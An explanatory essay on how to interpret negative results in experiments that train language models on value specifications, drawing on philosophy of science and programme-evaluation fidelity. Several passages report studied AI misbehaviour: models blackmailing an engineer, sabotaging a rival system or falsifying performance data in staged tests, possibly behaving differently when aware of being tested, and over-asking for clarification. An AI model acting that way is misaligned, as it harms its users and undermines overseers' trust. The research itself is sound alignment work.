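# Designing value-training experiments whose negative results can be interpreted

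## What is a value-training experiment, and why might one fail?

A value-training experiment tests whether training can give a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) a chosen set of values. Researchers begin with a value specification, a written statement of the values or rules the model should follow. They turn the statement into training data, train a model on it, and compare the model's behaviour with that of a similar model not trained on the data. The result is negative if the predicted improvement does not appear or the trained model behaves worse. Negative results are hard to interpret because either a bad specification or a badly executed training run can cause them.

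The two best-known specifications come from AI companies. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from its model Claude and explains why. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how the company's models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and behave safely. Specifications for research are often far smaller. A Google DeepMind team started from a short bulleted list of good traits in work reported in June 2026, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented seven-clause charter for assigning crews to trading voyages in a fictional world.

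### From a document to a trained model

A specification is a few pages long, or at most the length of a short book. Training uses millions of tokens (words or fragments of words), so researchers have a language model write most of the material. Anthropic has Claude write texts that help a future model learn the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might matter, and responses in line with it. Claude also ranks possible responses. Anthropic uses these texts and rankings at different points in training.

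Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large and varied body of text. Formally, pretraining adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize the sum of −log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token at position t. Developers do not usually aim this stage at values. But according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an account of Anthropic's own safety training, the model still picks up expectations about how AIs behave, some of them probably from science fiction.

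*Midtraining* is a loose term. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses a working definition of any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. In midtraining for values, the model trains on synthetic documents, which are machine-written texts that resemble ordinary pretraining data and describe the intended values or a model that has them. They might be blog posts, emails, forum threads or research papers. The model still just predicts the next token. Some researchers call the same procedure synthetic document fine-tuning, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) treats the two as mechanically equivalent.

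Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, and it has two main parts. In demonstration fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example conversations or actions that show the intended behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues built one such dataset by splitting the constitution into sections and generating situations in which a user wants advice on a hard ethical problem. Claude was instructed to follow the constitution when drafting a reply, and then rewrote the draft using the relevant section. The Google DeepMind team used a similar method and deleted the instruction before training, so that the model had to show the trait without being reminded.

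The other part is reinforcement learning. The model produces its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader can score responses against a specification, but much of modern reinforcement learning rewards correct mathematics or working code and is unrelated to the specification.

A value-training experiment directly tests an intervention, which consists of the data, their amount, their place in the training sequence and the training settings. Any conclusion about the values behind the intervention requires further steps.

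### Seven conditions for a positive result

Take an invented example. A team writes a specification with one rule: if you have made a mistake, say so. The team predicts that a model trained on this rule will hand over less work with a hidden error in it. To find out, the team gives 200 tasks to the trained model and to an untrained comparison model, and counts the finished tasks that contain an error the model did not mention. The comparison model leaves 60. For the trained model to do better, all of the following have to hold:

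1. The specification is sound, so that a model following it would leave fewer hidden errors.
2. The training data express the specification.
3. The model learns what the data express.
4. The dose (the amount of training) is large enough.
5. Later training preserves what the model learned.
6. The evaluation can register the change.
7. The difference exceeds what chance would produce.

Now suppose the trained model also leaves 60. Perhaps the rule was unsound. The model may admit every mistake it notices but not notice most of the hidden errors, so it can't admit those. If so, the team needed a rule about checking work.

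Alternatively, the rule was fine but the data did not express it. The model that wrote the documents filled them with scenes in which a user catches an error and the AI apologises gracefully. Those scenes teach the AI how to concede a mistake, but nobody in the 200 tasks points one out. Competent teams make this kind of error too. The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to teach "appropriate agency" with examples of a model asking for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable on its own, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

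Training on good data can also fail to change a model's behaviour. When asked about its values, the model in the example lists honesty about mistakes, but it still hides mistakes in its work. Early midtrained models at Google DeepMind had roughly this problem. They recalled the intended traits better than before but did not reliably act on them. Some models may be too small to respond to the training at all. Baines and colleagues midtrained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 1 million, 5 million and 50 million tokens, and its behaviour did not change with any of those amounts.

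With a more capable model, the only problem may be too little training data. If the team trained on two million tokens when fifty million would have worked, the count stays at 60. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which reported a negative result in March 2026, lists too few tokens as one possible explanation.

Value training can also work and then be undone by later training. For example, a model might learn to admit mistakes, then go through reinforcement learning on coding problems with a grader that prefers answers that look finished. Admitting mistakes lowers its score, so the model stops doing it before the test. Baines and colleagues showed that a small amount of later data can have this effect. They midtrained a model on their charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. In tests where the two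 differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the figure fell to 13%.

Even if every earlier step succeeds, the evaluation can miss the change in the model. Suppose the automated grader counts an error as disclosed only if the reply contains the word "mistake". If the trained model writes that the total in step two should have been 418, the grader marks the error as hidden. Real evaluations have subtler limits. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) test compliance with OpenAI's specification using 596 prompts and an automated grader. They acknowledge that the prompts are mostly simple everyday requests and that the suite gives a low-resolution picture. A model that had improved only under pressure, or only in long autonomous tasks,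 might look unchanged on it. A test also cannot show much improvement when scores are already near the best possible result. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that with enough demonstration data, one of their models came close to zero misconduct with or without midtraining, so the test could no longer show a benefit from midtraining.

Finally, an experiment can miss a real effect by chance. Suppose training cuts the rate of hidden errors from 30% to 25%. On 200 tasks, the trained model would average 50 hidden errors and the comparison model 60. Sampling alone gives the difference between the two counts a standard deviation of about nine, so roughly one in seven repeats of the experiment would show no improvement or a reversal. Training adds its own randomness, since two runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices, can yield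 models that behave differently. The remedy is to train several times, which is expensive. Baines and colleagues used one seed for most of their conditions, citing cost, while Li and colleagues used four for their main comparisons.

In all seven cases the team sees 60 against 60, so the count alone does not show which condition failed. Philosophers of science knew about this problem long before anyone trained a language model. Even a fairly careful team can have a condition fail. If it is 90% sure of each condition and treats the seven as independent, it should expect all of them to hold slightly less than half the time (0.9 to the seventh power is 0.48).

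### What exactly did not work?

If an experiment trains a model to value admitting mistakes and someone reports that it "didn't work", they could mean three different things. The value may be wrong, so that a model that truly held it would behave no better. The value may be right but poorly worded, so that the text fails to convey it. Or the value and the wording may both be fine, but this way of teaching the value does not work. People easily confuse these claims, though evidence for one can be almost no evidence for another.

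Teaching is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can keep the values fixed and change the method. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from acting unethically in staged situations that tempted it to, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining very similar temptations, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated responses in which the assistant still declined but also reasoned about its ethics, and the best version of that data brought the rate down to about 3%. The method mattered just as much for the advice dataset described earlier, which left misconduct at around 1% with the final rewriting step and 19% without it. These results come from one company and a narrow set of tests, but the values were the same throughout. A team that had run only the weakest version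 could easily have rejected the values as well as the data.

Wording is harder to separate out, though Li and colleagues made a good attempt. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules: the rules alone, the rules with the reasons behind each, and the rules with enough detailed subrules to match the length of the version with reasons. All three used the same amount of training data. Both additions improved behaviour. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify a harmful act. In one model, this happened at a rate of 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. One could object that a reason is itself a statement of value, so the experiment changed more than the wording. The objection has some force, and the boundary between the two claims is not perfectly sharp.

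The boundary is still useful, and critics of real specifications rely on it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found it philosophically much like its predecessor, which he had considered solid. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. If a model trained on that text did badly in such cases, he could attribute the failure to the examples rather than the values.

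The claim that the values themselves are wrong needs the most support, because it requires showing that a model actually adopted them and the predicted benefit was still missing. Companies rarely give this explanation. OpenAI gives four reasons why its released models fall short of the Model Spec: training lags behind revisions of the text, training sometimes teaches contrary behaviour by accident, no training covers every situation, and a model can learn the right outputs for the wrong reasons. All four are plausible, but they are all faults in training, and a company is less likely than an outsider to conclude that its own values are mistaken.

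The three claims call for different actions from a team deciding whether to drop an idea. If the teaching failed, the team should change the data or the dose and keep the specification. If the wording failed, it should rewrite the text. It should abandon the value only if the value itself is wrong. Abandoning a value by mistake is the most serious error, because the value then gets no second test with better data. The Google DeepMind team spent many weeks of staff time on midtraining without a positive result, and its models often lost basic capabilities along the way. Later versions did better on most of the team's safety tests. The researchers credit changes such as starting from a pretrained model and critiquing the documents more harshly, though they did not test most of these changes one at a time. If they had stopped a month earlier, their results would have suggested that the method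 does not work.

Persisting can waste effort too. If the team with the mistake-admitting rule has really overlooked the errors its model never notices, the result will still be 60 with better documents or triple the dose. Each attempt takes another training run, and after each one somebody can say that the training was probably too weak.

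## Why can't a failed prediction refute a value specification on its own?

Somebody can always say that the training was too weak, because the specification alone never implied the prediction. Write H for the hypothesis under test, that the specification helps. In the example about admitting mistakes, H is the first of the seven conditions. The other six are auxiliary assumptions, meaning anything besides H that must hold for the predicted result to follow. Call them A₁ to A₆, and call the predicted result (fewer hidden errors) O. When O fails to appear, the reasoning runs:

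- If H and A₁ and A₂ and … and A₆, then O.
- Not O.
- Therefore at least one of H, A₁, A₂, …, A₆ is false.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is very weak. Seven statements can be true or false in 128 combinations, and the failed prediction rules out only the one in which all seven are true. The specification is sound in 63 of the remaining 127 combinations.

Some claims can be refuted on their own. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, gives the example of Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. If enough observed positions of a planet don't fit any such ellipse, the law is false. Similarly, we can test the claim "The trained model hid fewer errors than the comparison model on these 200 tasks" by counting the hidden errors. But the team cares about the 200 tasks only as evidence about its rule, and inferring anything about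 the rule from the count requires all six auxiliary assumptions.

### How far does the problem reach?

Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his 1906 book on physical theory, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist can never test one hypothesis by itself, only a group of them together. One of his examples concerns polarized light. The physicist Neumann had assumed that such light vibrates parallel to a certain plane, and Wiener worked out that this would produce alternating dark and light bands on a photographic plate. The bands did not appear, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness recorded by the plate depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis survives if brightness depends on the average potential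 energy instead. A team that relies on an automated grader is in Wiener's position, because its conclusion about the specification also depends on its assumptions about how the grader works.

Duhem limited his claim to physics. He thought physiology was simpler because a scientist who expects that cutting a certain nerve root will stop movement but leave sensation intact can cut it and look. A physicist, in his view, needs theory even to read the instruments. Gillies agrees that the claim needs a limit but thinks Duhem drew it in the wrong place, because observation can directly refute some laws in physics but not some hypotheses in physiology. Value training resembles the nerve experiment only superficially. The team changes one thing and watches what happens, but it changes the training data in order to judge a page of rules.

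In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine went much further than Duhem. He held that experience tests the whole of human knowledge at once, including mathematics and logic, and that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one changes enough elsewhere. Gillies finds this less plausible than Duhem's version. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was off its predicted course, they had many assumptions to doubt, but the assumption that bees make honey from nectar was not one of them. The list for a value-training experiment is also limited. It may have more than seven items, but a team can write it down and work through it.

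Adolf Grünbaum attacked the strong form of the thesis in 1960. A failed prediction implies that some assumption is false, but not that a defender of H can always find new assumptions which, together with H, imply what actually happened. Logic guarantees only trivial ones, such as "if H is true, the count will be 60". Whether nontrivial ones exist depends on the case. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, adds that Grünbaum and others misread Duhem, who denied that an experiment can conclusively refute an isolated hypothesis but never said that every hypothesis can be saved.

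Grünbaum's point implies that anyone defending a specification has to do more than say "something else must have gone wrong". They have to name a fault that would have produced 60 against 60 and that the experiment could really have had.

### Judgement, and rescues that predict something

Duhem thought scientists should decide which assumption to drop by using "good sense", a trained judgement that goes beyond logic. His example is the physicist Biot, who defended the particle theory of light by adding one correction after another. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. When Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly, Biot stopped defending it. Logic would have permitted another correction, but Duhem thought that holding out any longer would have been unreasonable.

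Duhem admitted that good sense is vague, that opposing camps can both claim it for a long time, and that vanity makes scientists too indulgent towards their own systems. Gillies accepts the idea of good sense but thinks it needs further analysis. He points out that Duhem himself rejected both Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity, so understanding the logic of testing evidently isn't enough to give someone good sense. In value training, the people judging a failed prediction have often written the specification or built the training pipeline, and they will find it natural to blame the part they didn't work on.

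Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science writing around 1970, argued that scientists protect the central claims of a research programme, its "hard core", by blaming failures on the assumptions around it. He thought this was legitimate as long as the revised assumptions predicted something new and at least some of the new predictions came true. He saw revisions that only accommodated the failure as a sign that the programme was in decline.

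Two episodes that Gillies describes show the difference. In 1846 Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's theory and explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet. They calculated where it should be, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Leverrier then tried to explain why Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly more than Newton's theory predicted by proposing a planet closer to the Sun, called Vulcan, but nobody could find it. The discrepancy was only about 41 seconds of arc per century, less than an eightieth of a degree, and it looked like something a small correction would fix. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory, gave a figure of about 43 seconds without an extra planet.

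The two rescues looked equally good beforehand, but each led to a definite prediction and only one came true. "The training was too weak" leads to a definite prediction only if the team says how much training would be enough, for example that with fifty million tokens the model will leave fewer than 40 errors hidden. The Google DeepMind team's belief that its early failures came from the training has done fairly well by this test, since later versions of the training improved most of its safety results.

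Lakatos's standard is still loose. The philosopher Deborah Mayo notes in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) that he conceded a defender can protect any hard core "progressively" in this way. With enough ingenuity, a team can always find another rescue that makes a new prediction, so it needs some rule for when to stop. The standard also doesn't indicate how much confidence the specification deserves in the meantime.

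### Dividing the blame with probabilities

Bayesian philosophers answer that last question by treating probabilities as degrees of belief and revising them with Bayes' theorem. The more likely a possibility made the observed result, the more credibility it gains.

For a value-training experiment, H is defined as before, and A is the assumption that the intervention was strong enough, in a broad sense that covers four of the seven conditions: the data express the specification, the model learns it, the dose is large enough, and later training preserves it. Suppose the team treats H and A as independent and gives H a probability of 0.6 and A a probability of 0.5, which is about right if it is 84% sure of each of the four conditions.

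If H and A are both true, the probability of a negative result is 0.1, because the evaluation or bad luck might hide a real effect. If either is false, the probability is 0.9. The table shows the probability of each case multiplied by the chance of a negative result in that case. The last column repeats the calculation for a team whose earlier checks had raised the probability of A to 0.95.

| Specification helps (H) | Intervention strong enough (A) | Chance of a negative result | With A at 0.5 | With A at 0.95 |
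|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 | 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.030 | 0.57 × 0.1 = 0.057 |
| Yes | No | 0.9 | 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.270 | 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027 |
| No | Yes | 0.9 | 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.180 | 0.38 × 0.9 = 0.342 |
| No | No | 0.9 | 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.180 | 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 |
| Total | | | 0.660 | 0.444 |

The new probability of H is the sum of the two rows in which H is true, divided by the total. With A at 0.5, this is (0.030 + 0.270) / 0.660, or about 0.45, which is only a small drop from the team's starting value of 0.6. With A at 0.95, it is (0.057 + 0.027) / 0.444, or about 0.19, and most people would now call the specification a poor bet. Both teams saw the same negative result, but the second learned far more from it because of work it had done before the experiment.

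By the same arithmetic, repeating the same experiment adds little evidence against H. Suppose the first team uses the same data and dose, changes only the random seed, and gets another negative result. The probability of H falls only from 0.45 to 0.43, and no number of further repeats will take it below 0.43. The repeats make it more certain that H and A are not both true, but they don't show which one is false. A team that mistakenly treated the strength of the intervention as independent in each run would put the probability of H at 0.32 after two failures.

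Michael Strevens published a general formula for this limit in 2001. If a result bears on H only by ruling out the combination of H and A, then

P(H | not both) = P(H) × (1 − P(A | H)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A | H)),

where P(A | H) is the probability of A if H is true. Putting in 0.6 and 0.5 gives 0.30 / 0.70, which is 0.43. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that the condition is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. A real result usually carries more information than "not both".

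*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) describes a supporting case from physics, an experiment by Einstein and de Haas on whether tiny circulating electric currents cause magnetism. The measured effect was wrong by a factor of two, and nobody could explain why. Physicists still took the experiment as strong support for the theory, because without such currents there was hardly any reason to expect such an effect. Similarly, if a team predicts that hidden errors will fall from 60 to 20 and they fall only to 40, the prediction has failed, but a useless specification would seldom produce a drop that large. The team would lose evidence if it recorded only that the prediction had failed.

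### Why Newton's theory had better protection

Dorling's best-known example, which he first analysed in 1979, seems at first to support keeping a specification after a failed prediction. Astronomers had observed that the Moon appeared to be speeding up. Laplace's calculations seemed to show that Newton's theory explained this, but Adams found a mathematical error in them, and the observation became an anomaly for the theory. Astronomers remained almost as confident in Newton's theory as before, and instead gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

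Dorling asked whether this was reasonable or merely stubborn. He gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption about friction 0.6. He also estimated that only about 2% of the belief in rival theories belonged to rivals that would produce such an acceleration without help from friction. In terms of odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false), his formula gives

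new odds on Newton = 9 / (1 + 0.02 × 1.5) = 8.74,

where 9 is the prior odds on Newton and 1.5 the prior odds on the assumption about friction. The probability of Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897. The assumption about friction drops from 0.6 to about 0.003.

Dorling shows that a hypothesis can take the blame even when it starts out more probable. If he swaps the priors, so that Newton's theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption about friction at 0.9, Newton's theory falls only to 0.56 and the assumption still falls to 0.067. The 2% protected Newton's theory, because hardly any rival could explain the result either and so the result gave nobody a reason to switch.

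A value specification has no such protection. Its main rival is the hypothesis that the specification does nothing useful, which predicts a negative result extremely well. Dorling draws the same contrast with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline. The alternatives to Marx's theory easily explained why living standards rose, so the failure counted heavily against his theory. In cases like this, Dorling's formula simplifies so that the new odds on the theory equal the old odds multiplied by the probability that the auxiliary assumption is false. Doubt about the training is therefore almost the only thing that can protect a specification from a negative result. A team cannot cite Newton to excuse a negative result unless it has independent reason to think the training was weak.

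### When the specification and the training are not independent

The table treats whether the specification is sound and whether the training was strong enough as independent, but they may well not be. A specification that requires subtle judgement might help more than a crude one and also be harder to teach. If A is still 0.5 overall, but 0.3 when the specification helps and 0.8 when it does not, the negative result lowers H only from 0.6 to 0.52.

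The dependence can also run the other way. A careful team may be good at writing both rules and training data. Some qualities of a text, such as the reasons Li and colleagues added to their rules, may also make it both a better guide and easier to learn from. If A is 0.7 when the specification helps and 0.2 when it does not, the overall figure is again 0.5, but H now falls to 0.36.

So the same negative result can leave the probability of H anywhere from 0.36 to 0.52, depending on how H and A are related, which few teams will have thought about. Dorling found that in his historical cases he could usually make the auxiliary assumption independent of the hypothesis by defining it narrowly. In value training, "the intervention was strong enough" is probably too broad. "The grader recognises an admitted error however the model words it" is much better, because its truth has no obvious connection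 with whether the rule is wise. The dependence also matters much less once A is close to certain, because little doubt about A remains.

### Testing the assumptions separately

In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo (1997) objects to the whole Bayesian treatment. She calls it "Dorling's homework problem", in which one starts with the verdict scientists reached and finds degrees of belief that justify it. Somebody who wants the opposite verdict can find beliefs that justify that one instead. The table shows how easy this is. An enthusiast who starts with H at 0.95 and A at 0.6 will end with H at 0.90 and A at 0.19, so the result that counted mainly against the specification in the last column now counts mainly against the training. Both calculations are correct, and they disagree only because the starting beliefs differ.

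A Bayesian can reply that the starting beliefs need reasons too, and that the enthusiast has not given any. This is fair, but the Bayesian has then largely conceded Mayo's point that the main task is to get evidence about the auxiliary assumptions. She wants that evidence to come from severe tests. An assumption passes a severe test if the result fits it and would very probably have fit it less well had it been false. Such a test need not involve H, so a team can establish that its grader works without taking a view on the specification.

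Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must infer an illness from its effects on the whole body, and not to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart. Mayo accepts the comparison but argues that doctors don't need to dissect a patient, because they have tests for particular conditions. A strep test, for example, can establish a throat infection without a list of every other possible cause of a sore throat. A value-training team is arguably better placed than the doctor, since it can read its training data, question the model at intermediate stages and give the grader examples with known answers.

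Mayo also uses separate tests to rule out bad excuses. If someone blames a failure on a particular factor, the researcher gives that factor every chance to produce the same result. If the result does not appear, the excuse fails. For example, if the team with the mistake-admitting rule blames later training on coding problems, it can test a copy of the model saved before that training. If the copy also leaves 60 errors hidden, the coding training cannot have removed any improvement that this test could detect.

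Excuses found by searching the data deserve particular suspicion. Mayo imagines a researcher who expects a substance to cause lung cancer and finds no excess of cases. The researcher might search the data until they find that the exposed group took more vitamins, then say that the vitamins offset the danger. Or they might switch the outcome from lung cancer to cholesterol because cholesterol happens to be raised. Either move greatly increases the chance of finding support for a false idea. A team that examines only 20 unrelated side measurements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent improvement when nothing has changed.

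In practice, severity and Bayesian updating differ less than this dispute suggests. Raising A from 0.5 to 0.95 takes a check that multiplies the odds by 19, such as one that strong interventions pass 95% of the time and weak ones 5% of the time. If weak interventions pass 60% of the time, passing raises A only to 0.61, and the negative result then lowers H to 0.41 instead of 0.19. Asking a model to recite its intended values could be a lenient check of this kind, given that the early Google DeepMind models could recall theirs without reliably acting on them. A Bayesian would treat passing such a check as weak evidence, and Mayo would not consider the check severe. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) reaches a compatible view from the tradition of Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute its theories. It argues that scientists can grade auxiliary assumptions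 by how well they have stood up to tests, and that this guides practice as well as the Bayesian method does.

Each check has auxiliary assumptions of its own. For example, a team validates a grader by comparing it with labels written by people, who may be wrong. A failed prediction therefore never logically proves that the specification is at fault. But this doesn't make every explanation equally plausible, because some of the assumptions can be checked independently. Two people can reread a disputed label in a minute without assuming that the specification is good or bad.

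The standard is still hard to meet, because for A to reach 0.95, the team must be nearly 99% sure of each of its four conditions, assuming they are independent. The easiest condition to check is whether the data express the specification, because the team can read the documents before training.

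## Did the training data express the specification?

Evaluators of schools, clinics and social programmes have faced a version of this question for decades. If a school adopts a new reading programme and the pupils' scores do not change, the programme may be a bad idea, or the teachers may have left out half of it. Evaluators call the first theory failure and the second implementation failure. Blaming a programme that was never properly delivered is a Type III error, named to follow the statistician's Type I error (seeing an effect that isn't there) and Type II error (missing one that is). Evaluators guard against it by measuring fidelity, which is how closely the delivered intervention matches the intended one.

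Negative results are common in education research. *A Framework for Learning from Null Results* cites a 2013 review of 77 sound trials that the research arm of the US Department of Education had commissioned or funded. Only seven found positive effects. Officials had commissioned many of the trials because they already doubted the programmes, so some of the other 70 probably tested bad ideas. But we can't tell from the count alone which trials those were, and which tested good ideas that were hardly used in classrooms.

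Low fidelity seems to go with negative results. Hill's *Why Evidence-Backed Programs Might Fall Short in Your School* (2021) describes a review of 72 studies she did with Anna Erickson. Where schools did not adopt or keep up a programme's elements, evaluations found few benefits for pupils. Moderate and high fidelity tended to produce similar benefits, so the loss came mainly from serious lapses. The University of Cambridge's *Poor fidelity may mean effective education strategies never see light of day* reports a steadier decline in thousands of simulated trials, where each 5% of fidelity lost cut the effect by 5%. Hill's evidence is probably the better guide because it comes from real schools, but on either account a small lapse should not eliminate a large effect.

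A small share of the training texts can change what a model learns. Baines and colleagues reversed their model's usual behaviour by changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples, because those were the only ones in which the charter's choice of crew was not the cheapest. So a team that finds that 98% of its documents are sound still needs to know what a model would learn from the other 2%.

### From classrooms to documents

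*A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) is the usual starting point for measuring fidelity. It defines fidelity as adherence to the plan in content, coverage, frequency and duration. Quality of delivery and participant responsiveness affect how much adherence a programme achieves. In one evaluation it describes, staff at a residential drug treatment programme for adolescents logged their hours. They had spent only about half the required time on the prescribed activities, which readers would want to know before interpreting the outcome data.

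Each component has a rough counterpart in a training corpus.

| Component | In a school programme | In a training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do lessons teach what the manual prescribes? | Do documents express the clauses they are meant to teach? |
| Coverage | Do all the intended pupils take part? | Does each clause have documents for the situations it governs? |
| Frequency | How often do lessons take place? | How often does each clause come up? |
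| Duration | How long does the programme run? | How many tokens does the model train on? |
| Quality of delivery | Do teachers teach the material well? | Are the documents clear, consistent and varied? |
| Participant responsiveness | Do pupils engage with the lessons? | Does the model learn what the documents teach? |

These categories fit model training loosely in places. Pupils can miss lessons, but a single model receives all the training data, so coverage has to refer to clauses and situations instead of people. Frequency and duration together make up the dose. Measuring responsiveness requires testing the trained model. A team can judge the remaining parts, which are content, coverage and quality of delivery, by reading the data.

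The language model that writes the documents takes the teacher's place, and it may handle some clauses of the specification worse than others. Carroll and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners were almost twice as likely to follow detailed, clear recommendations as vague ones. A vague clause probably causes similar trouble, because the model may interpret it differently in each document.

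An older version of the framework also checked that the comparison group had not received the treatment. This is easy to overlook in value training. Ordinary assistant data already contain many polite admissions of error, so a model trained only on those data may have been taught much of the intended lesson. If so, the two models could score the same even though the value is sound and the documents are good. The team should run the same audit on the comparison model's data.

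### Auditing a corpus clause by clause

Fifty million tokens is about 100,000 short documents, too many for people to read. A practical way to audit them is to split the specification into clauses, have a language model grade documents against each clause, and have people check a sample of the grades.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows that even long specifications can be split into testable statements. The researchers drew 205 statements from Anthropic's constitution and 197 from OpenAI's Model Spec. They tested finished models against these statements and found that each company's newer models broke its specification less often. As outsiders, they could not tell whether the improvement came from training on the specification, better training in general or the models' awareness of being tested. A company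 could check its own training data against the same statements to learn which clauses the data covered.

Even a short rule contains several clauses. "If you have made a mistake, say so" applies to errors a user has pointed out and to errors nobody has noticed. It implies that the admission should appear where the reader of the work will see it, and that the model should not confess to errors it hasn't made. An audit of 20,000 documents for the invented experiment might come out like this:

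| What the rule asks | Documents that express it | Documents that distort it | Documents that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit an error a user has pointed out | 14,200 | 500 | 20 |
| Admit an error nobody has noticed | 310 | 1,900 | 140 |
| Put the admission where readers will see it | 260 | 700 | 60 |
| Don't confess to errors you haven't made | 90 | 1,300 | 30 |

A document distorts the second clause if, say, the assistant warns that its work "may contain inaccuracies" but doesn't mention the one it knows about. It contradicts the clause if the assistant hides the error and this is presented as acceptable in the story. A grader asked only whether each document was about admitting mistakes would have passed most of the corpus. The 200 test tasks depend on the second row, where fewer than 2% of the documents express the clause and nearly half as many contradict it. A negative result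 from this corpus would therefore reveal very little about the rule.

The machine's grades need checking because rare faults are hard to count. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 documents contradict a clause, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It will flag 360 real contradictions and 588 documents with no contradiction, so most of its flags will be wrong and contradictions will look more than twice as common as they are. People should therefore read samples of both the flagged and the unflagged documents, without seeing the grades first. If they read 300 unflagged documents and find no contradiction, they can be 95% confident that contradictions make up less than about 1% of the unflagged group, which could still be 190 of its roughly 19,000 documents.

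Programme evaluators rarely show that their fidelity measures are valid. Rhoads, Montrosse-Moorhead and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Fidelity*, report that fewer than 5% of the studies in an earlier review gave any evidence of this. They think language models could make fidelity cheaper to measure, but only if evaluators compare the output with expert ratings. Anthropic's experience supports the warning. Kutasov and colleagues filtered training examples with the preference model that scored responses in the company's reinforcement learning, and the result was worse than when they used a specially instructed language model as judge. They believe the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in those situations, much like Claude, the model they were trying to correct.

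In the earlier calculation, the team began 84% sure that its data expressed the specification and needed to be nearly 99% sure. Passing an audit can raise its confidence that far only if a faithful corpus is about 15 times as likely to pass as an unfaithful one. If faithful corpora pass 95% of the time, unfaithful ones must pass no more than about 6% of the time. The team can estimate the pass rate for unfaithful corpora by building small corpora with deliberate faults, such as one in which users always find the errors, and counting how many pass.

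### When every document looks right

An audit also has to measure the right thing. The first transcripts that Kutasov and colleagues tried would have scored perfectly on a count of refusals, yet training on them had only a modest effect on misconduct.

The researchers got better responses by adding instructions when generating them. The most effective set described an assistant that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception, and objects openly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. In a transcript written without such instructions, an AI that inspects fishing vessels faces a suggestion to sabotage a rival system. It discusses the rival's safety failures at length and then says it won't sabotage the system. In a transcript written with the instructions, an AI tempted to alter performance data reasons that this would falsify records, agrees that the test is unfair,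 and decides to raise the issue through proper channels. Both decline, but only the second explains much of the ethics behind its decision. Training on responses of the second kind worked much better. The researchers saw similar results after cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so dataset size does not explain the improvement.

Data that looked less like the test worked better still. Three million tokens of the advice dataset, in which the user rather than the assistant faces the dilemma, worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the scenarios that imitated the test. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader set of alignment tests. The comparison shows that resemblance to the test is a poor measure of whether data teach a value, though the two datasets differ in several ways and it doesn't show which difference mattered.

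The researchers also removed steps from the process that produced the advice data. Without the step that improved the users' questions, misconduct was 2%, which was within the margin of error. Removing the final rewrite of the responses had a far larger effect. That step gave Claude both the relevant part of the constitution and a second attempt, so the second attempt may account for some of the benefit. In *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), one round of revision made synthetic documents more effective, but a second round made no difference or did slight harm.

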